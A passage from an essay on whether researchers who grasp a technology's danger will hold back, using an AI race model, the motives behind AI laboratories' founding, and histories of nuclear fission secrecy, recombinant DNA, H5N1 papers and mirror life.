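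Some physicists were never persuaded. On 29 March 1951 Wheeler wrote to Richard Feynman, his former student, estimating the chance of war by September at 40 percent or more. He asked Feynman to consider joining the project, but Feynman declined.

Even with these qualifications, the episode counts against the second step. The people who best understood the weapon had called it evil, and a deeper understanding made several of them more willing to build it. Something similar could happen with AGI, because a researcher who finds a method that works also learns that a rival could find it. The researcher has less reason to expect a rival to find it if the discovery depended on a rare idea. Bethe called Teller's insight a stroke of genius, and Oppenheimer doubted that the United States would have had the bomb by 1954 without the ideas of 1951. Neither took this as a reason to expect the Soviet Union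 to fail, and in November 1955 Soviet physicists tested a bomb that worked on a similar principle.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that know the risk and race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

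A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, because the team gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does. But the cut also adds ε to the danger in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(en), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

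Teams make different choices when they know more. In the table, k is en − e + 1, and Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the second team.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own | c/k | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ < k; otherwise (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to this |

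Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, a maximum capability of 2, and actual capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If neither knows anything about capabilities, both choose complete safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and wins, with a 25 percent chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, because at any higher level its score would fall below the 1.1 that the weaker team could reach by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 60 percent.

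Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk is 0 if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, even very strong teams cut corners whenever they are close in capability. But more information can also lower the risk. If the capabilities were 1.9 and 0.5, the leader would take a 5 percent risk when it knew only its own capability, and none when it could see how far behind the other team was.

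Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively in the first situation, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. A team that discovered the foundations of AGI would know much more about where it stood. In the example, the average risk rises from 0 to 33 percent once every team knows its own position, even if no team tells the others anything. Keeping quiet would prevent only the further rise to 42 percent.

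The teams in the model also know exactly how likely their choices are to cause a disaster, but they still cut corners. Having more teams raises the risk in most cases. With five instead of two, the three averages become 60, 67 and 67 percent. Less enmity lowers the risk, and two teams with an enmity of 0.5 face average risks of 0, 19 and 23 percent.

That last result still allows the claim to be partly true. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is a strange attitude for anyone who thinks the disaster would kill everybody. If both teams came to see losing as much less bad than a disaster, with an enmity of 0.1, the risk with full information would fall from 42 to about 5 percent. Seeing the danger could therefore make builders more careful, if it made them mind losing less. The model cannot show whether seeing the danger would make them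 stop, because every team in the model has to race.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally, including those that took precautions, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, a reader objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to be effective at all, which would give teams a reason to take precautions even in a race. That seems right for faults that show up before a team wins the race, but not for those that appear only once its AI is powerful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that although secrecy lowers the risk when enmity is high, it can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

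Later work disagrees about whether a larger shared danger would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because waiting risks second place. This might happen if, for example, a firm is certain its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. The firm then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, so only the prize affects its choice. But if waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the size of the catastrophe also affects the firm's choice.

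*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for a national race, including that another actor is racing or probably will. It argues that racing is a poor policy even for people who share much of that outlook. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence instead of a race.

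### How fear of AI helped to found the laboratories

The founders of four well-known laboratories worried about AI before starting them, or started them partly because of that worry. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The following year, in an exchange on LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Google bought the company in 2014 and, according to press reports at the time, agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal.

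That purchase led others to fear Google as a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and others started in December 2015. The email expresses two of the motives for building, the beliefs that q is nearly 1 and that Google is the wrong builder.

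In OpenAI's founding announcement, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could damage society enormously "if built or used incorrectly". They wanted there to be a leading institution, when such AI came within reach, that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The founders soon applied the same reasoning to each other. In a 2017 email that also came out in the lawsuit, Sutskever told Musk that the founders shared his fear of Hassabis creating an AGI dictatorship, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure that let Musk become a dictator himself.

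OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that the company would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. But the charter also said OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over AGI's effects.

In 2021 Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) justifies building advanced AI on technical grounds, because some of the most serious safety problems may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers can hardly solve them without access to such systems. In the 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

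Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure safety stayed ahead, and that their business model would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure.

The founders' defence has some merit. Google already had money, computers and many of the best researchers, so a few worried people could not have stopped the field by staying out of it. Laboratories that build powerful models can also study how those models fail, and other companies can copy any precautions that work.

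Their critics reply that each new laboratory changes the race it joins. In December 2015, days after OpenAI's announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* that sharing research with everyone would leave careful and careless developers equally well equipped, and that the careless ones would win because they skipped the precautions. OpenAI was founded partly out of concern that Google might be careless. It later became much less open, but it was still an extra competitor, and that gave Google a reason to hurry. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had comparable chatbots but had been slow to offer them to the public. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard.

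A builder who enters the race for the sake of safety also needs money to stay near the front, and that need has changed what founders could promise. OpenAI's 2015 announcement described an organization that did not need to make a financial return. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors up to a hundred times what they had put in, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff.

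The founders' estimates of their own safety have a simpler problem. If the leaders of four laboratories each believe that AGI would be safest in their hands, at least three of them are wrong. People who think highly of their own judgement are also more likely to start a laboratory than people who are just as worried but less sure of themselves. The founders' confidence is therefore weak evidence that m is lower for them.

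None of this shows that the founders were insincere. Someone who builds only because others will should be willing to stop if the others stop too, as Fermi and Rabi were in 1949, while someone who builds for money or for the beauty of the problem has no such reason to welcome an agreement. The heads of several leading laboratories called for a slowdown in 2026. This fits the first motive, but they could ask for a slowdown without giving up much. A better test would be whether they accepted a binding limit that made them lose their lead.

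## Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1945: physicists who saw the danger early

The closest historical test of the claim began in January 1939, when physicists around the world learned that uranium nuclei can split. Several saw almost at once that this might lead to a bomb. No government had told them to keep quiet, so they had to decide for themselves whether to publish, and many of their letters survive. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces Katja Grace's study of the best known of them, Leo Szilard, whom people cite as having foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and reduced the risk. Grace set out to check whether that was true and whether his case held any lessons for advanced AI.

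### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, fled from Germany to England in 1933. That September, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would use up a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not yet know of any element that behaved like this, though he wrongly suspected that beryllium might.

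Leo Szilard feared the idea of a nuclear chain reaction from the start. He patented it to gain some control over its use and, since patents normally become public, persuaded the British government to keep this one secret. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reports that he had anticipated explosives by 1934 and that the government had accepted the secret patent by 1936. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other.

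The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that British physicists received Leo Szilard coolly. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, and they disliked scientific secrecy on principle.

Szilard was afraid of atomic bombs years before anyone knew how to make one, whereas the claim assumes that researchers understand the method first and become afraid later. Some of his fear seems to have come from a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells described atomic bombs. Szilard later wrote that when he heard about fission, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me". His fear didn't stop him from looking for a method. He spent much of the five years before December 1938 testing elements, then gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty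 to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later his friend Eugene Wigner told him that Otto Hahn had split uranium in Berlin. On 26 January 1939 Szilard cabled London to reinstate the patent.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Fission would allow a chain reaction only if the splitting nucleus released enough neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to reach the two people he thought most likely to look for these neutrons, Enrico Fermi at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot in Paris. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that he asked the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret, and that Fermi answered "Nuts!"

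Fermi told Szilard and Rabi that there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Both men had the same evidence and could understand it, so a better grasp of fission would not necessarily have made them agree.

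Szilard was not the only one at Columbia to think of secrecy. On 27 January, John Dunning, whose group had just confirmed fission there, wrote in his notebook that they had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what the release of atomic energy might mean internationally. But Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), who quote the notebook in *Nuclear Fission*, point out that the news was already out. Fermi and Niels Bohr had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the day before, and newspapers soon had the story.

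In a letter of 2 February, preserved in their correspondence, Szilard told Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, someone might be able to build bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general", particularly in the hands of certain governments. Physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals. They had not yet decided, and Szilard said he would cable Joliot if they did. He hoped there would be too few neutrons to worry about.

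Szilard's appeal to Joliot was weak because he had no permanent job and was asking Joliot only to be ready for a later request. Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. Joliot's group could reasonably conclude that Fermi would publish first if they waited. When no cable came, they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea.

Meanwhile Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, which produces slow neutrons when placed inside a block of beryllium. If uranium exposed to them gave off fast neutrons, those had to come from fission, because the source produced none. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn ran the experiment at Columbia and saw fast neutrons within an afternoon. "I knew that the world was headed for trouble," Szilard wrote in *America 1938 through November 1940*, a later outline for his memoirs. Fermi's team also found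 the neutrons, using a different method and Szilard's source.

### How the agreement of 1939 failed

German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. The next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then met Fermi in Washington and argued against publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality. After a long discussion he said this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, so the journal held the papers back.

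Fermi and Szilard were still in Washington when they learned that Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi concluded that there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that no one had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, because they could read his work while he could not read theirs. They left the decision on whether to publish to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

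Szilard used the delay to organize. On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a proposal that addressed several common objections to secrecy. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Bohr doubted that a bomb was practical or that the secret would last, but agreed to cooperate.

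The French cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and then that Joliot thought they should publish. On 19 April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he understood his reasons, but that the people Szilard had contacted were not the only ones working on fission, and newspapers were already explaining how much energy it might release. He supported an agreement in principle, but said it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. This condition was impossible to meet because some of those laboratories were in Germany, and Szilard wanted to keep the results from them.

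Joliot described these as his only reasons, but Weart, drawing on the French scientists' later recollections, found several more. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of science. The group feared that others would get the credit, and that without it they would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two Central European refugees. An American news release had wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of work in Washington, so the Americans already seemed to be leaking results. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Henry Smyth's official American account of 1945, mentions only that an American letter had appeared in the *Physical Review* before everybody had joined the agreement.

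Pegram then allowed Columbia to publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Szilard had told Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, about the Columbia results after Goldhaber promised to keep them secret. Rabi found out that Goldhaber knew and wrongly inferred that the results were common knowledge.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Within days George Thomson warned the British government, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Another German physicist, Georg Joos, wrote to the education ministry (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). On 29 April officials and scientists met in Berlin and decided to secure Germany's uranium.

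Weart's claim that the effort came "within an inch of success" seems too generous. Bohr and Fermi discussed chain reactions openly at a meeting in Washington that same month, and in June a Berlin physicist, Siegfried Flügge, published a review that described an extremely violent explosion. Joliot's cooperation might have delayed the German programme, but probably not for long once the subject was in the newspapers.

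### The censorship of 1940

Szilard kept trying, and in July 1939 he told Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions and that physicists might later set up "a second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld most work of military interest. Scientists in the United States, which was still neutral, went on publishing.

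In early 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot's group on uranium in water. He concluded from their measurements that uranium in graphite, a form of carbon, would probably sustain a chain reaction. He wrote this up and sent it to the *Physical Review* in February with a request to delay printing. Szilard did withhold the paper, as Weart says, but his reminiscences show that he also used it as a threat. The American government had done little about uranium since the previous autumn, so he and Albert Einstein planned to let officials know that the paper would appear unless they asked him to hold it back and took some action on uranium.

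That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939, and asked Fermi not to publish. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on how a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that might itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

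These arrangements depended on Szilard hearing about each paper in time. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made neptunium, the step before plutonium in Turner's scheme. They had not seen the danger of their discovery because they had not connected it with fission. Turner had not realized that he was describing the easiest route to a bomb.

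Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed turning the private appeals into a formal system, in April 1940 according to Smyth or about the beginning of June according to Weart. The National Research Council, an advisory body of scientists, formed a committee on publication, and Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee. Journal editors sent him any paper they were unsure about. He usually circulated it to the other members, who included Pegram, Wigner and Harold Urey, and then told the editor whether to print it. A withheld paper could still go to a limited number of people in the field. Breit promised to publish it eventually with its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit.

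The scheme was voluntary, but within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American journals published on fission. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*. The details did not appear until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy.

Physicists had not changed their views on openness in principle. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Germany was then defeating France, which also removed the most troublesome competitor. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard had lacked. Nearly all important American physics papers went through a few journals, so Breit needed to persuade only their editors rather than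 every physicist.

### Whether the secret about graphite mattered

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite was convenient, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

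Weart argues that publishing Fermi's number might have led the Germans to take a different approach and conceivably changed the course of the war. Reed likewise treats Bothe's conclusion as an experimental error that sent Germany towards heavy water. If they are right, keeping this one figure secret may have been the most useful result of the physicists' silence.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject the story of Bothe's mistake. They translated the German reports and recalculated the measurements with a modern simulation. The table shows how strongly each material absorbs slow neutrons, in millibarns, where lower is better.

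| Measurement or estimate | Absorption |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon: Heisenberg's prediction, 1939 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon: Anderson and Fermi's secret figure, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Pure carbon: Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 ± 1 |
| Pure carbon: modern simulation | 3.15 |
| Highest value at which a reactor could work, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| Siemens graphite: Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 9.2 |
| Siemens graphite: corrected by Park and colleagues | 7.7 |
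| Graphite made for the first American reactor: corrected by Park and colleagues | 4.1 |

Bothe overestimated how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons, partly because he missed the boron in his sample. Boron absorbs neutrons so well that a few parts per million spoil graphite for use in a reactor. But he was right that the graphite he had was impractical. Even its corrected neutron absorption is barely below the limit for a chain reaction, so a reactor built from it would have been far larger than the American one. The Americans succeeded because they made graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke they found in Pennsylvania. German manufacturers had also used American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940.

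Fermi made his measurement that April. If he had published it, German physicists would have seen a figure that matched Werner Heisenberg's prediction, and Bothe might have suspected impurities sooner. The Germans would still have needed a source of pure coke. Another German, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron anyway within a few months of Bothe's test. The German army knew about the boron by February 1942, when it judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce and handed the project to a civilian ministry.

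Park and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that secrecy about graphite made much difference, though an encouraging measurement in 1940 might have led Germany to search harder for better material. Secrecy inside Germany may have harmed the German project as much. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly.

The graphite work also shows that independent discoveries can come close together. Fermi and Bothe burned samples of graphite within two weeks of each other in January 1941, and both found that the ash absorbed less than they expected. Their colleagues, Szilard in the United States and Hanle in Germany, each suggested that boron had escaped during the burning.

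Other physicists had Turner's idea too. In July 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for explosives. In December the British physicist John Cockcroft also recommended investigating plutonium. Keeping Turner's paper secret therefore gained the Americans about two months over German theorists, who never had a working reactor in which to use the idea. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) lists the basic concepts as one requirement for an atomic bomb, along with a major political commitment, raw materials and several demanding methods of separating uranium. Secrecy could protect the concepts, but the other requirements were the greater obstacle in Germany.

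### Flerov notices the silence

Soviet scientists learned from American papers while they were being published, and later from the fact that they had stopped appearing. In February 1941, Maslov argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, citing recent research, most of it published abroad. He wanted the Soviet Union to organize work on military uses.

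The Nuclear Museum credits Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak with discovering in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. By 1942 Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that he came across recent foreign journals and saw that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build one too.

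The censorship worked as intended in that Flerov learned nothing about graphite or plutonium, but he did learn that people who understood fission thought it worth hiding. It is unclear how much difference his letter made, because the Soviet government, which ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, also had spies. Scientific Russia says that the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed the Western project. The documents in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) show that an extraordinary amount of detail reached Moscow during the war. Breit's committee could not stop spies by keeping papers out of journals.

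### What the physicists did besides keeping silent

Szilard tried to start an American uranium project while still trying to keep its results secret. In July 1939, worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, he and Wigner drove to Long Island to see Einstein, who had not heard that a chain reaction was possible. They first planned to warn the Belgians, but the economist Alexander Sachs advised them to go to President Roosevelt instead. In a letter dated 2 August, which Szilard drafted and Einstein signed, they warned that a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port. Sachs delivered the letter in October, and Roosevelt appointed a committee, which promised $6,000 for materials.

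Fermi and Szilard worked together on the reactor that started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. After most people had left, Szilard shook Fermi's hand and said that the day would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind". In January 1944 he nevertheless urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium work before the army took over, to speed up the bomb. He reasoned that unless someone used atomic weapons in the current war, the public would not grasp how destructive they were or accept the sacrifices that peace would require. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered, and he was circulating a petition against using the bomb on Japan.

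Szilard withheld results for years but hardly held back from the research itself. His fear of Germany explains both, since a secret project would deny Hitler the results and might still produce a bomb before he did. Fermi had thought the danger remote and the secrecy absurd, yet he built the same reactor as Szilard. Knowing how frightened each man was in 1939 would have helped little in predicting whether he would work on a bomb.

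Some physicists refused to work on the bomb. Badash and colleagues name several, including Joseph Platt, who turned it down and worked on radar, and Max Born, whose colleagues did not ask him to join because they knew he was opposed. Volney Wilson asked to leave chain-reaction work at Chicago, but changed his mind after the attack on Pearl Harbor and later joined the Los Alamos laboratory. None of these refusals dates from 1939, and most came in 1942 or later. Badash and colleagues found no record of anyone raising a moral objection at the Washington meeting of April 1939, where physicists openly discussed whether a bomb could wreck New York. Most of them thought such a weapon was too far off to require a decision.

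The clearest case of restraint is that of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project from Britain because he wanted a deterrent to a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in December 1944, after hearing that Germany had abandoned its effort. As far as historians know, he was the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. More than a thousand people, including technicians and soldiers, stayed at the laboratory.

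In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use the weapon. His departure could not influence many of them, because he had agreed not to tell them his real reason for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

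### How the four steps fared

The evidence for the first step, that understanding reveals the danger, is mixed. Many nuclear physicists thought of bombs within days of hearing about fission, but they disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility. In April 1939 Bohr said that making one "would take the entire efforts of a country". He was nearly right about the difficulty, but wrong to think it made a bomb unlikely. That June the German-born physicist Rudolf Peierls hesitated to publish a paper on the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. He published it because he had convinced himself that ordinary uranium would not explode and that separating out uranium-235, the isotope that would, was impractical. In early 1940 he and Otto Frisch calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Peierls's deeper understanding did reveal the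 danger, but only after he had published an important part of the theory.

Most of the physicists did not take the second step, from seeing the danger to holding back. Peierls and Frisch responded to their calculation by telling the British government how to make a bomb, and their work revived the British and American projects. Rotblat is better evidence for this step, but he had understood the danger for years before he left. He left when he stopped believing that Germany would build a bomb first, and most of his colleagues who heard the same news kept working. The later argument over the hydrogen bomb was similar, in that expectations about the Soviet Union mattered as much as horror of the weapon.

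This history fits the third step better. Physicists with a strong tradition of openness kept important results out of print for years, at first though no law required it. But they still shared papers with colleagues, recorded who had been first, and told their governments what they thought a bomb could do. A country without a bomb project would have found it hard to tell this silence from the reflective silence that the claim describes.

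As for the fourth step, enough physicists kept silent to keep fission research out of the American journals, but too late to prevent the German and Soviet programmes from starting. Conditions for silence were unusually good, because the field was small, it had few journals, and almost all the physicists feared the same enemy. Even so, their silence could at most have slowed their rivals, and it did not slow the Manhattan Project, which produced the first bomb.

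## Restraint and secrecy in biology and cryptography

The fission physicists kept results out of the journals while many of them helped to build a bomb. Biologists, by contrast, have several times stopped experiments and publicly explained why. Cryptography has a longer tradition of secrecy because much of the field developed inside intelligence agencies.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents. That summer Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of the instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. Berg at first thought Pollack was exaggerating, but after asking other scientists he couldn't rule out the risk, and he postponed the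 experiment.

Few people knew more than Berg about joining pieces of DNA, but the warning came from Pollack, who studied tumour viruses.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published a much easier method of joining DNA and copying it in bacteria. In July 1974, in a letter to *Science*, Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria copy. They acknowledged that their concern was based on potential risk, not demonstrated harm. They could not enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

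The moratorium withheld nothing. Cohen and Boyer's method was already in print, and the letter told every reader which experiments its authors feared most.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. By then Watson wanted to drop the restrictions he had asked for. The lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents. On the last day, the participants agreed to let most of the experiments resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, but to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The organisers had made agreement easier by leaving biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

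The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders in June 1976. It began to relax them a few years later, as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than people had feared.

Commercial interests were already straining the arrangement. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech. Early in 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they later destroyed the clones. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to agree on rules early with the wider public, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late."

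### The influenza papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. They wanted to learn whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature and which changes health officials should watch for.

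Fouchier told *Science* magazine that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He saw at least some of the danger, but instead of keeping the work secret, as the claim predicts, he wanted to publish it because he believed that would help people prepare for a pandemic.

The push to withhold details came from outside the labs. In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals delayed the papers while officials looked for a way to give those details to people with a good reason to see them. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments. They defended the work and said the pause would give governments and the public time to discuss it. The pause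 was voluntary, but it followed weeks of public alarm, and governments and funders could have imposed stricter limits.

Nobody found a practical way to redact the papers. Experts who met at the World Health Organization that February favoured full publication after a delay, partly because they could not see how to decide quickly who should get the details or how to stop those people from passing them on. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and twelve to six to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence for his manuscript, and he applied under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

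The researchers continued the pause until January 2013, so the methods came out while their developers were still not using them. The US government then went further than the researchers had, and from October 2014 to December 2017 it stopped paying for new experiments likely to make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous work of this kind.

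### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same set. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise much of what they attack by its shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill bacteria probably could not infect it.

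In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in the *Science* article *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They asked funders not to support such work and explained their reasoning in a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

Adamala's laboratory in Minnesota builds synthetic cells, and she had been working towards a mirror cell. She gave up that goal after studying the risks with other specialists. Of the cases here, hers comes closest to the first half of the claim, since she was trying to build the thing, saw the danger and stopped. But knowing how to build cells had not been enough to show her the danger. Immunologists and ecologists, whose fields cover what a mirror bacterium might do if it escaped, helped write the article.

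The mirror life researchers also publicized the threat. Their detailed description created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but the idea was already public and some laboratories had funding to pursue it. Those laboratories would have carried on if the researchers had kept quiet. Even with the published description, a malicious reader would still have faced years of difficult work.

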